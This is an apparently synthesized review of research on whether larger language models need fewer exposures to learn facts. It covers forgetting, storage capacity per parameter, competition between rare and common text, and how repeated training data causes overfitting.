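Chang and colleagues avoided the counting problem by inserting 120 passages about invented entities into the pretraining data of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training from versions of each model saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. In the condition that repeated passages verbatim, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart.

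After each exposure, the probability the model gave to the correct phrase rose quickly, then fell as training moved on to other text. It didn't fall all the way back before the next exposure, so the gains added up. Chang and colleagues measured the gain from each exposure by subtracting the log probability just before it from the highest log probability in the next 50 steps. The first exposure to a passage gave the largest gain, and later ones gave smaller, roughly equal gains.

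The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, whether the passages appeared once or ten times. Both started with the same learning rate, so bigger weight updates don't explain the larger model's advantage, as they might in some of the recitation experiments. More pretraining didn't increase the gain per exposure. A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from each exposure than one trained on 170 billion, even when the researchers held the learning rate constant across the three pretraining stages. Longer pretraining therefore helps mainly by giving the model more mentions to learn from.

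The gains faded at a similar rate in both models. After the last of the ten exposures, each tenfold increase in training steps erased roughly a quarter of the total gain. Because forgetting follows a logarithmic curve, small differences between the curves lead to large differences in how long a gain lasts. Chang and colleagues extended the curves to estimate when each gain would disappear. The table gives their estimates for verbatim repetition in the models that had trained on about 500 billion tokens, assuming the published logarithms are base 10.

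| What the model had to complete | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence from the passage | 40 billion tokens | 105 billion tokens |
| The same sentence reworded | 39 billion tokens | 95 billion tokens |
| A sentence combining several parts of the passage | 49 billion tokens | 209 billion tokens |

If a fact appears less often than the interval in the table, the model loses what it gained from one mention before the next, so it would never learn the fact, however long training continued. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. They estimate that the larger model could gradually learn a fact that appears once every 70 billion tokens, but the smaller model could not.

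The thresholds are long extrapolations, since the researchers followed the models for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, after the insertions ended. The larger model's usual learning rate was also lower, which slows forgetting, so size may not account for the whole difference. Batch size had an even bigger effect. When the researchers cut it from 2,048 sequences to 128, the larger model's threshold for the original sentences fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of that drop occurs because the smaller batch means 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text.

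### From higher probability to a correct answer

Chang and colleagues measured probabilities rather than answers, so their experiment doesn't show how many exposures either model needs before it can answer a question.

Two experiments with smaller models give a rough idea of that number. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, models with 360 million parameters were trained on invented facts, then tested on them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained models with about 42 million parameters. Those models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and their recall rose from 20% to 80% somewhere between about 10 and 100 exposures.

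Here the smaller models needed far fewer exposures. The two experiments used different facts, tests and training settings, and these differences evidently mattered more than an eightfold difference in size. So we can't work out the effect of size by comparing one number from each of several papers.

Lu and Zhang mainly studied numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number in its calculations. Training with 4-bit numbers takes fewer computing resources than training with the usual 16-bit ones, and it raised the prediction error by at most 2%. But to reach the same recall as 16-bit models, the 4-bit models needed about 1.3 times as many exposures when they trained on biographies alone, and about 1.5 times as many when the biographies were mixed with web text. A large model trained at low precision could therefore lose part of the advantage of its size.

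Their method would also work for comparing model sizes. They plot recall against the number of exposures for two models, then measure how far apart the curves are at several levels of recall. The result, which they call the exposure multiplier, is the factor by which one model needs more exposures than the other.

### How much a model can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how much factual knowledge fits into a model of a given size, in bits. If a person's birth city is equally likely to be any of 200 cities, knowing it takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that gives the right city a probability of one in ten has stored about 4.3 of those bits.

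Allen-Zhu and Li generated up to 20 million invented people with random names and attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models from scratch on biographies of these people. Then they measured the prediction error only on the words that carried information, ignoring stock phrases such as "was born in". They calculated the stored information as follows:

bits stored = N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

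N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. p₁ is the average prediction error for a name, and p₂ is the average prediction error for a person's full set of attributes. If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, p₂ is zero and each person contributes log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits, on top of the bits for the name. If the model gives every possible combination equal probability, p₂ is the natural logarithm of S₀ and the second term is zero. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

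Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was at least 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about half the people after fine-tuning on questions and answers about the other half.

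After 1,000 exposures, an ordinary model stored only about 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts, even though the mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token.

### Trading size for exposures

These figures imply that doubling a model's size can cut the number of times it must see each fact by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer wants a model to store 10 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs 5 billion parameters and 1,000 exposures to each fact. At 1 bit per parameter, it needs 10 billion parameters but only 100 exposures. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the larger model would take about a fifth as much compute to train.

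We shouldn't extend the pattern to 20 billion parameters and 10 exposures, because Allen-Zhu and Li established the ratio at only two exposure counts. The example also assumes that the ratio holds for models 10 to 20 times larger than any they trained.

A larger model seems much less able to make up for fewer exposures when the training text contains other material. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with seven-eighths of the tokens drawn from descriptions of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The amount of useful information stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. After 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the extra text. Doubling the model's size would do little to offset a loss that large. Extra text that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, so the damage came from the huge number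 of facts too rare to learn. Ordinary web text contains many such facts.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity more strictly, using real facts from a table of company records. They counted how many facts a model could learn while still answering at least 95% of them exactly. Each fact was a separate training example with the same wording as the test question, so one epoch gave one exposure. With the number of epochs fixed, capacity rose in a straight line with model size. With the size fixed, it followed this curve:

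C = C* − α exp(−β × epochs)

C is the number of facts the model can hold, and C* is the limit C approaches with unlimited training. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 epochs, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Models trained for fewer than about 35 epochs could memorise almost nothing to the required standard.

If both laws hold together, a larger model could store a given set of facts in fewer epochs, but even an enormous one would still need about 35. Lu and colleagues fitted the curve for a single model size, though, so they don't know whether that minimum falls as models grow. The minimum also doesn't apply to all learning. Orhan's pretrained models could complete new sentences after two or three exposures, although he chose the training settings for that purpose and tested the models immediately.

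Lu and colleagues also estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters to memorise all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 epochs. That count excludes the table that converts tokens into numbers. The largest model they trained had about 300 million parameters on the same count, so the estimate extends their straight line to a model more than 3,000 times larger.

### Is the limit real?

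The straight line could partly reflect inadequate training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments were too short and their training settings weren't tuned carefully enough. They trained tiny models on random facts for up to 40,000 exposures each, and searched widely for the best settings. The number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, capacity grew much more slowly.

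Most of this improvement over 2 bits per parameter depends on which parameters we count. Every entity here had its own row in the table that converts tokens into numbers, so the table grew with the dataset, and for the largest dataset it held 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, their models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, and the figure had almost stopped rising. Using up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li therefore made little difference to how much the models stored per parameter.

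The exact limit depends on the task. Basareh and colleagues cite another estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from models trained on random sequences. But the estimates are close enough to suggest that a model of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information, no matter how many times it trains on the same facts.

### Room for one more fact

Knowing how much a model can store in total doesn't let us predict how many exposures it needs to learn a single new fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people takes up about 48 bits, plus the name. If the model fails to learn about that person after five exposures, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

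Learning a single fact depends on how much each exposure raises the probability of the right answer and how much of that gain later training removes. Chang and colleagues measured both, whereas capacity experiments measure how many facts a model retains when it has to learn them all together.

The two questions are still connected, because facts compete for the same parameters. Basareh and colleagues found that training slowed dramatically as a model approached the smallest size that could hold its dataset. Lu and colleagues trained a model on company longitudes and then on book authors. Its recall of the longitudes fell to zero, compared with 21% for a model trained on the longitudes alone. A small model that is nearly full may therefore need more exposures to learn and keep a new fact than a larger model with unused capacity.

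The tenfold saving in the worked example applies when a developer fills a model with facts from scratch. It doesn't predict how many exposures an existing model needs to learn a few new facts. The closest evidence for that case is Chang's comparison of two model sizes, in which the larger model gained more from each exposure.

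## Why would a larger model need fewer exposures?

Two closely related explanations have the most experimental support. One is that a small model forgets what it learned from rare text, because training on common text overwrites it before the rare text appears again. The other is that a small model has limited capacity, and using it for common text improves the model's predictions more than using it for rare facts. Larger models might also learn faster because they already know more or because developers train them differently, and existing experiments don't fully rule out either possibility.

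### How common text overwrites rare text

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues began with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It learns up to 32 prediction tasks at once, some common and some rare. Each task depends on several features, or patterns in the input, and the network can represent only as many features as its width. The researchers ranked the features by utility:

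utility of a feature = how often its task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

The best network of width N provably keeps the N features with the highest utility and ignores the rest. It may therefore keep a common feature that helps slightly instead of a rare one that helps a lot.

Training moves the network towards this ranking. At first, common tasks cause most of the weight updates, because they appear often and the network still gets them wrong. As the network learns them, these updates shrink. Their maximum size is proportional to the square root of the error that remains on the common tasks, so if that error falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the maximum falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

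A narrow network has no room for all the common features, so it never finishes learning the common tasks, and they keep producing large updates. When an example of a rare task appears, the weights move a little towards solving it, and the next batches of common examples move them back. A wide network has almost finished learning the common tasks, so their updates are small and mostly preserve what it learned from the rare example. The next rare example then adds to it.

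Huang and colleagues illustrate the loss with two tasks that share a single neuron. Each update on the common task removes a fixed fraction of what the neuron has learned about the rare one. If that fraction is 2%, then 82% of that learning remains after 10 updates on the common task, but only 13% after 100. With a second neuron, each neuron specialises in one task, and the model retains what it has learned about the rare one.

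### How wide is wide enough?

A network can keep a rare feature once it is worth at least as much as the least useful common feature that would otherwise take its place. The smallest width at which this happens is the critical width:

N_crit = the smallest N for which μ_N ≤ π_r λ_r

Here μ_N is the utility of the Nth most useful common feature, π_r is how often the rare task appears, and λ_r is how much the rare feature reduces the error on that task.

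Suppose, using invented numbers, that the i-th common feature has a utility of 1/i² and the rare feature has a utility of 0.0025. The 19th common feature has a utility of 1/361, or about 0.0028, which is higher than the rare feature's. The 20th has a utility of 1/400, which equals the rare feature's 0.0025, so the critical width is 20. A network of width 10 would keep replacing the rare feature with common ones, however long it trained.

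If the width doubles to 40, the least useful common feature is worth 1/1,600, a quarter as much as before. The rare task can then appear a quarter as often and the network will still keep it. If both networks train on the same amount of data, the larger one needs only a quarter as many exposures to the rare task.

The factor of four depends on the invented utilities. If they fell as 1/i instead, doubling the width would only halve the required frequency. Doubling the width also multiplied the total number of parameters by about 3.5 in the larger language models that Huang and colleagues trained. The condition only determines whether a network can keep a feature, not how many exposures it needs to learn one.

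### Testing the overwriting account

The most direct test varied the delay between exposures without changing their number. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch, so the task made up the same share of training regardless of the gap. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned a little each time the task returned but forgot nearly all of it before it returned again, while wide networks retained enough for later exposures to add to. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

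The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two invented tasks. They chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller. In the addition task, it must predict the token for the last two digits of the sum. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing.

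They varied the frequency of the planted examples from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones did. They also solved the held-out examples, so they had learned the rule and not just memorized answers. At one example per batch, a full run of about 50,000 steps includes each of the 5,000 training examples about ten times on average.

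Here too, the error on the task was higher when the researchers planted a group of examples at long intervals than when they planted one in every batch, although the total number of examples was the same. Short gaps made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues also looked for interference in the updates. They picked neurons involved in the comparison task, worked out which update direction would improve the task most, and measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the actual updates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. In batches that contained planted examples, the similarity was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied so much from batch to batch that the planted examples barely stood out. Ordinary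 text alone produced a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in that model, compared with almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model.

These measurements fit the account, but they are weaker evidence than the gap experiments. A positive similarity means ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task on average, so any harm must come from the swings. Random directions are also closer to perpendicular in a larger space, so we would expect a difference between models of these sizes even if it had no effect on learning.

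Huang and colleagues don't claim to fully explain why size helps. They didn't test very large models, or models trained for unusually long for their size. They also chose task frequencies similar to those of comparable tasks in ordinary text, so much rarer tasks may behave differently. Both planted tasks are rules with thousands of examples, and a model may accumulate evidence for a rule differently than it accumulates mentions of one fact.

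### When a fact isn't worth the space

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning facts under a size limit is like packing a knapsack. A model can use the same capacity to store facts, which lowers its error on the few pages that state them, or to learn patterns that lower its error on the rest of the web. Training favours whichever use lowers the overall error more. If the facts are rare enough, a model may store almost none of them, even when it has room for them all.

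This account predicts sudden thresholds, and Gu and colleagues found them. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each. At a fixed mixing ratio (the share of the training text made up of biographies), small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size, recall jumped to more than 60%.

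Changing the mixing ratio had a similar effect. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its recall climbed steadily once they made up more than 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies to learn went from almost no recall at 30% to about 80% recall at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed thresholds in the mixing ratio.

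Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on text in which 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the total, and it learned almost none of them. When they kept only half of the biographies and repeated each one twice as often, the model scored 37% on the full set. When they kept 62.5%, it scored almost zero. The model therefore had room for hundreds of thousands of biographies, but it stored them only when each one appeared often enough.

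The theory also gives a formula for how often a fact must appear:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. The predicted exponent is α + 1, where α measures how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. They measured 1.152, using models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn a fact that appears about one-fourteenth as often.

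Open models show a similar trend. Within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, although the effect of size differed between families. These results are less precise because they rely on Wikipedia page views to estimate how often facts appeared in training.

The two accounts have nearly the same condition for learning something rare. Learning it must reduce the error by more than learning the common material that would otherwise take up the space. But Gu and colleagues describe how a fully trained model divides its capacity, which depends on overall frequency. Huang and colleagues describe how learning proceeds during training, and their gap experiments suggest that the spacing of exposures matters too.

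The thresholds in the biography experiments are sharp partly because every biography is equally common, so a model crosses the threshold for all of them at once. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues point out that a mixed collection may show a more gradual change.

### Learning sooner, or learning at all

If a large model knows a fact that a small model doesn't, the small model may only need more exposures to learn it, or it may never learn it from that mixture of text.

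Both happened in the OLMo experiments. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models with the same error on ordinary text had about the same error on the task, whatever their size. Larger models reached the same errors sooner. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one by one, and each levelled off at a different error. In the simple network, even training for ten times as long didn't help with tasks that exceeded its capacity.

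Gu and colleagues also tried training for longer. With biographies making up 20% of the text, they trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens and the 410-million-parameter model on about 128 billion. By their token counts, the smaller model was exposed to each biography about 3,200 times and the larger one about 200 times (the paper swaps these two figures), but both still recalled almost nothing.

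The difference between learning slowly and never learning is gradual. As the researchers reduced the share of biographies, the training needed to reach 40% recall at first rose in proportion to their scarcity, then much faster. At a 25% share, reaching 40% recall took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

The number of exposures a larger model saves depends on how close the exposure frequency is to the smaller model's threshold. If the frequency is well above that threshold, the larger model might need half as many exposures. If it is below, the smaller model can't learn the material from any number of exposures at that frequency, so there is no ratio to calculate.

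A small model can still learn the same material if it appears more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a task may be more efficient than building a larger model. Fine-tuning can raise the frequency much further, because the new text can make up the whole batch. If these accounts are right, fine-tuning removes much of the competition from common text, so fine-tuning experiments may underestimate how much size helps in pretraining.

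The capacity-allocation theory describes models at the end of long training, so it may not explain the jump in recitation between 13 and 70 billion parameters, which Singh and colleagues measured after only 50 steps on the target pages.

### Exposures before the first fact

Some early exposures may prepare a model to recall facts in general. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues trained models on facts about invented individuals and found three phases. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which birthplaces occurred most often. Their scores then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about any individual. They began to connect individuals with their attributes only after this plateau.

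The researchers attribute the plateau to the development of recall circuits, which use attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text) to retrieve what the weights store about a name. To test this, they gave a model attention patterns taken from different stages of another model's training. Patterns from later stages were more useful, and most of the improvement came during the plateau.

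The length of the plateau depended more on the training data than on model size, so a larger model may not need many fewer exposures to get through it. A pretrained model has presumably built these circuits already, which may be one reason Orhan's pretrained models needed so many fewer exposures than models trained from scratch on invented facts.

### Faster learning or slower forgetting?

A larger model could need fewer exposures because it learns more from each one or because it forgets less between them. The evidence conflicts on which matters more.

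Forgetting is a large part of the problem. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts quickly damages a model's memory of old ones. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models began to forget even passages that had been planted 256 times.

Larger models seem to forget less. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models of several sizes on English until all had the same prediction error, then trained them on Spanish to a common target. The larger models lost less of their English. Size helped because it left more unused capacity. A model with 6 million parameters forgot more if it had trained longer on English before starting Spanish. Mixing in passages like those the model had trained on before, including ones it generated itself, reduced forgetting more than extra size did.

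*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* gives more direct evidence that overwriting is weaker in larger models. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used simulated updates to estimate how different texts affected a model's memory of a passage, with 32 passages of each kind. Updates from other text tended to erase memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the corpus, but less so in larger models. These updates had almost no such effect on memorised passages with five copies or fewer, which may explain how a model could memorise them from so few exposures.

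However, Eichin and colleagues report that their results contradict Tirumala's finding that larger models memorise faster. Chang's results with invented facts show almost the opposite pattern, because the bigger model gained more from each exposure but forgetting was similar in both models. These studies measured different things on different texts, and Chang's two models may both have been large enough to avoid the worst overwriting, so it is too early to conclude that larger models need fewer exposures mainly because they forget less.

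### Do larger models learn faster because they know more?

A fact is easier to learn if the model already partly knows it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 pairs of medical terms and catalogue codes, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. The model learned a pair after 2.9 epochs on average if at least one of those answers was right, and after 11.4 if none were. Each epoch included five wordings of each question, so these averages correspond to roughly 15 and 57 exposures. Partial knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appeared in medical articles.

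The experiment used only one model, so it gives no direct evidence about size. But if a larger model has partly learned more facts before fine-tuning, it will seem to learn faster during fine-tuning. Part of its lead will come from earlier exposures that nobody counted.

Invented facts remove this head start, but a larger model may also have more related knowledge to connect them to. A model that knows a lot about botany might more easily learn who founded the Kelvane seed bank. Researchers know little about this effect. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found no earlier work on which known facts a model can build new ones on. In its experiments, the best predictor of whether a model could build on a known fact was how easily a linear formula could read that fact from the model's internal values before fine-tuning. Whether the model could recall the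 fact was a worse predictor. So two models with equal recall scores may differ in how well they build on what they know.

Two results above suggest that prior knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Nguyen's larger networks memorised random strings after fewer presentations, though random strings have no connection to anything a network already knows. Chang's models gained no more per exposure after longer pretraining, although they had presumably learned many more facts by then. If general knowledge made new facts much easier to learn, we would expect the later versions to gain more.

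### Learning rates and amounts of text

Differences in the learning rate are harder to rule out. Huang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their OLMo models, so the larger ones didn't benefit from a higher rate, but a single rate may suit some sizes better than others. Gu and colleagues varied the peak rate sixteenfold and the batch size fourfold, and the effect of the mixing ratio followed the same pattern throughout. They ran these checks only on the 70-million-parameter model, so we can't tell from the results whether tuning each size separately would change the comparison between sizes.

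A higher learning rate doesn't always help a model learn more facts. The 1-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* learned the largest share of new facts in the last 20,000 steps of pretraining, when its learning rate was lowest, possibly because a high rate strengthens the effect of each exposure but also overwrites earlier learning faster. Marek and colleagues found that lower rates in fine-tuning reduce forgetting, though training then takes more steps.

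Huang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both compared model sizes on the same amount of text, so their main results can't be explained by larger models training on more text, as they often do in practice. But the smaller models trained on more text per parameter. In a full run, the 20-million-parameter OLMo model trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter and the 4-billion-parameter one on about 45, so the small model had probably used a much larger share of its capacity. A large model that trained for long enough might lose some of its advantage as its spare capacity ran out.

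### Telling the explanations apart

If overwriting is important, spreading the same number of exposures further apart should hurt small models most. The simple network behaved this way. A stronger test would plant single facts in language models of several sizes and vary the gaps between exposures while keeping the overall frequency fixed. If only how capacity is divided matters, the gaps should make little difference.

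If prior knowledge helps larger models learn from fewer exposures, their advantage should shrink for facts unrelated to that knowledge. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), although it predates today's models. Its training data included facts that fit a pattern, such as different primates eating fruit, and facts with random attributes. Researchers could include both kinds equally often in the training data for models of different sizes. They would also need to tune the learning rate for each size, to check that the advantage doesn't come from unsuitable settings.

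Testing models immediately after an exposure and again after a delay would distinguish faster learning from slower forgetting. Orhan's larger models mostly needed slightly fewer exposures even when tested straight after training. That difference can't be due to later text overwriting what the models learned, although the training sentences may have interfered with one another. Repeating Chang's step-by-step measurements at more than two model sizes, with matched learning rates, could settle the question for facts.

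## Does repeated text harm larger models sooner?

When the total amount of training text stays the same, repetition usually starts to harm larger models after fewer repeats. Stronger safeguards during training and mixing in plenty of fresh text delay the harm. Even when repetition harms a larger model sooner, that model often still ends up better than a smaller one.

Repeated text can harm a model by causing it to overfit. During the first few passes over a text, the model learns words, grammar and facts that also help it with other texts, so its prediction error falls on both the repeated text and new text. In later passes it mostly learns the exact wording, so its error on the repeated text keeps falling while its error on new text levels off and then rises. The training error therefore does not reveal the overfitting. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues,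 2023) found that the models with the fewest unique tokens had the lowest training error and the highest error on new text.

A model can learn a document well enough to reproduce it perfectly and still overfit, becoming worse at predicting other documents.

### When part of the text repeats

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small subset that the model saw many times. When that subset was 100 million tokens repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text almost as badly as a normally trained model with 340 million. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less damage.

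Hernandez and colleagues use rough arithmetic to explain why repeating only a tenth of the training text could harm a model so much. An 800-million-parameter model has an average error of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size has about 2.2. If the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth perfectly, and performs like the smaller model on the rest, its average error is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising.

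Repeating a subset of the training data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, and that number was lower for larger models. A subset repeated only a few times is too large and seen too rarely for the model to memorise, while one repeated thousands of times is so small that storing it takes little capacity. At 1,220 repeats, the harm was greatest in models with 10 to 100 million parameters, which performed like models about half their size. At 122 repeats, it was greatest in models with about 1 billion parameters. According to the fitted curve, a model ten times larger enters the harmful range at a quarter to a third as many repeats.

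Larger models also left the harmful range after fewer repeats, so a larger model isn't more vulnerable at every number of repeats. At 1,220 repeats, the 1-billion-parameter model was past the worst point and performed like a model 0.8 times its size.

Hernandez and colleagues extended the curve to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted that training on text just twice would significantly harm them. I put little weight on that prediction because it assumes that such a model trains on only 100 billion tokens, and they tested no methods for preventing overfitting.

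Repeated text also harmed some abilities more than others. When it made up 3% of the training tokens, models predicted new text only as well as models 1.15 times smaller, but they could be as bad as models three times smaller at continuing a paragraph that the prompt had already repeated several times. Memorising the repeated text seems to have displaced some of the general mechanisms for using a prompt.

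### When all of the text repeats

In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the entire training set. They trained T5 models, which fill in missing stretches of text, on 34 billion tokens once, 537 million tokens 64 times or 134 million tokens 256 times. They concluded that larger models overfit more, partly because their largest model, trained on 134 million tokens, did worse than the next largest, trained on 537 million. Those two models differed in the amount of training text as well as in size, so comparing them can't show whether larger models overfit more.

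Their other experiments are more convincing. They halved the number of parameters by using each layer twice, or doubled it by adding experts, while keeping the computation per token about the same. The models with more parameters overfitted more. Raising the computation up to fourfold without adding parameters made no clear difference. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise reports that overfitting in mixture-of-experts models grows with total parameters, whether a developer adds experts or enlarges them.

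Repetition did less harm when there was more text to repeat. Over 256 passes, Xue's model got worse during training on 134 million tokens but not on 537 million, so the number of repeats alone doesn't determine when overfitting starts.

Muennighoff and colleagues tried to put a price on repetition, using about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with an error only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They summarised the value of repeated text in a formula:

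D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" fits the formula D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)), where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the paper estimates it at 15.4. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, 16 passes are worth about 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

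"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" used the same kind of curve for parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text as it did for repeats, and estimated the constant for parameters at 5.3. By this estimate, extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast as repeats, so the paper recommended training smaller models for more epochs.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) traced the figure of 5.3 to a poorly fitting baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted that baseline to another group's training runs, and it explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-pass runs. A baseline fitted to those runs explained 99% and raised the constant to 3,294, which means that extra parameters lose almost no value.

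Muennighoff's formula also can't represent harm. It allows repeats to become worthless but never damaging, and the researchers left out most of the runs in which the error rose again. Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty to the predicted error, which in its simplest form is:

penalty = P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant that depends on the training settings. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty for each repeat, so the larger model reaches the same penalty after half as many repeats.

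A larger model can still be the better choice, even though it tolerates fewer repeats. Lovelace and colleagues compared models trained on 500 million unique tokens with the same computing budget. A model with 2.2 billion parameters needed only 3 epochs to predict new text better than one with 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs or one with 700 million trained for 10.

### Stronger regularisation

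Regularisation methods discourage a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training text. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, which erases patterns that the training text doesn't keep reinforcing.

Xue and colleagues found that dropout helped most, provided they tuned it for the largest models. By the usual rule, their 134 million tokens were enough for a model with about 16 million parameters, but with tuned dropout, results kept improving as models grew to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding weight decay to dropout made training fail.

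Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, had more success with weight decay. They asked how good a model could become with only 200 million training tokens but unlimited computing power. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even with the best number of epochs for each. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together, every increase in size helped. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay.

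| Parameters | Best epochs, usual weight decay | Best epochs, tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

Regularisation doubled the useful number of epochs at every model size, but the two larger models still performed best with half as many epochs as the two smaller ones. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. The higher weight decay also made models slightly worse when they were trained on each text only once.

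Error on repeated text keeps falling as models grow, but the gains shrink quickly. Kim and colleagues fitted the error of their tuned models as 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. The fitted error is about 3.78 at 150 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, only 0.04 above the limit of 3.43 for larger models. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered the estimated limit to 3.34, so the 200 million tokens evidently contained more than a single model had learned from them.

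### A few documents among fresh text

Most developers who want to teach a model something specific repeat a small collection of text while continuing to supply new text. This harms the model much less than repeating all of its training text.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained models with 101 to 805 million parameters on a limited amount of German text mixed into a practically unlimited supply of English, then measured the error on new German text. The best number of repeats for the German text reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual advice of about four when a whole corpus is repeated. Larger models overfitted sooner here too, but they reached a lower error before overfitting.

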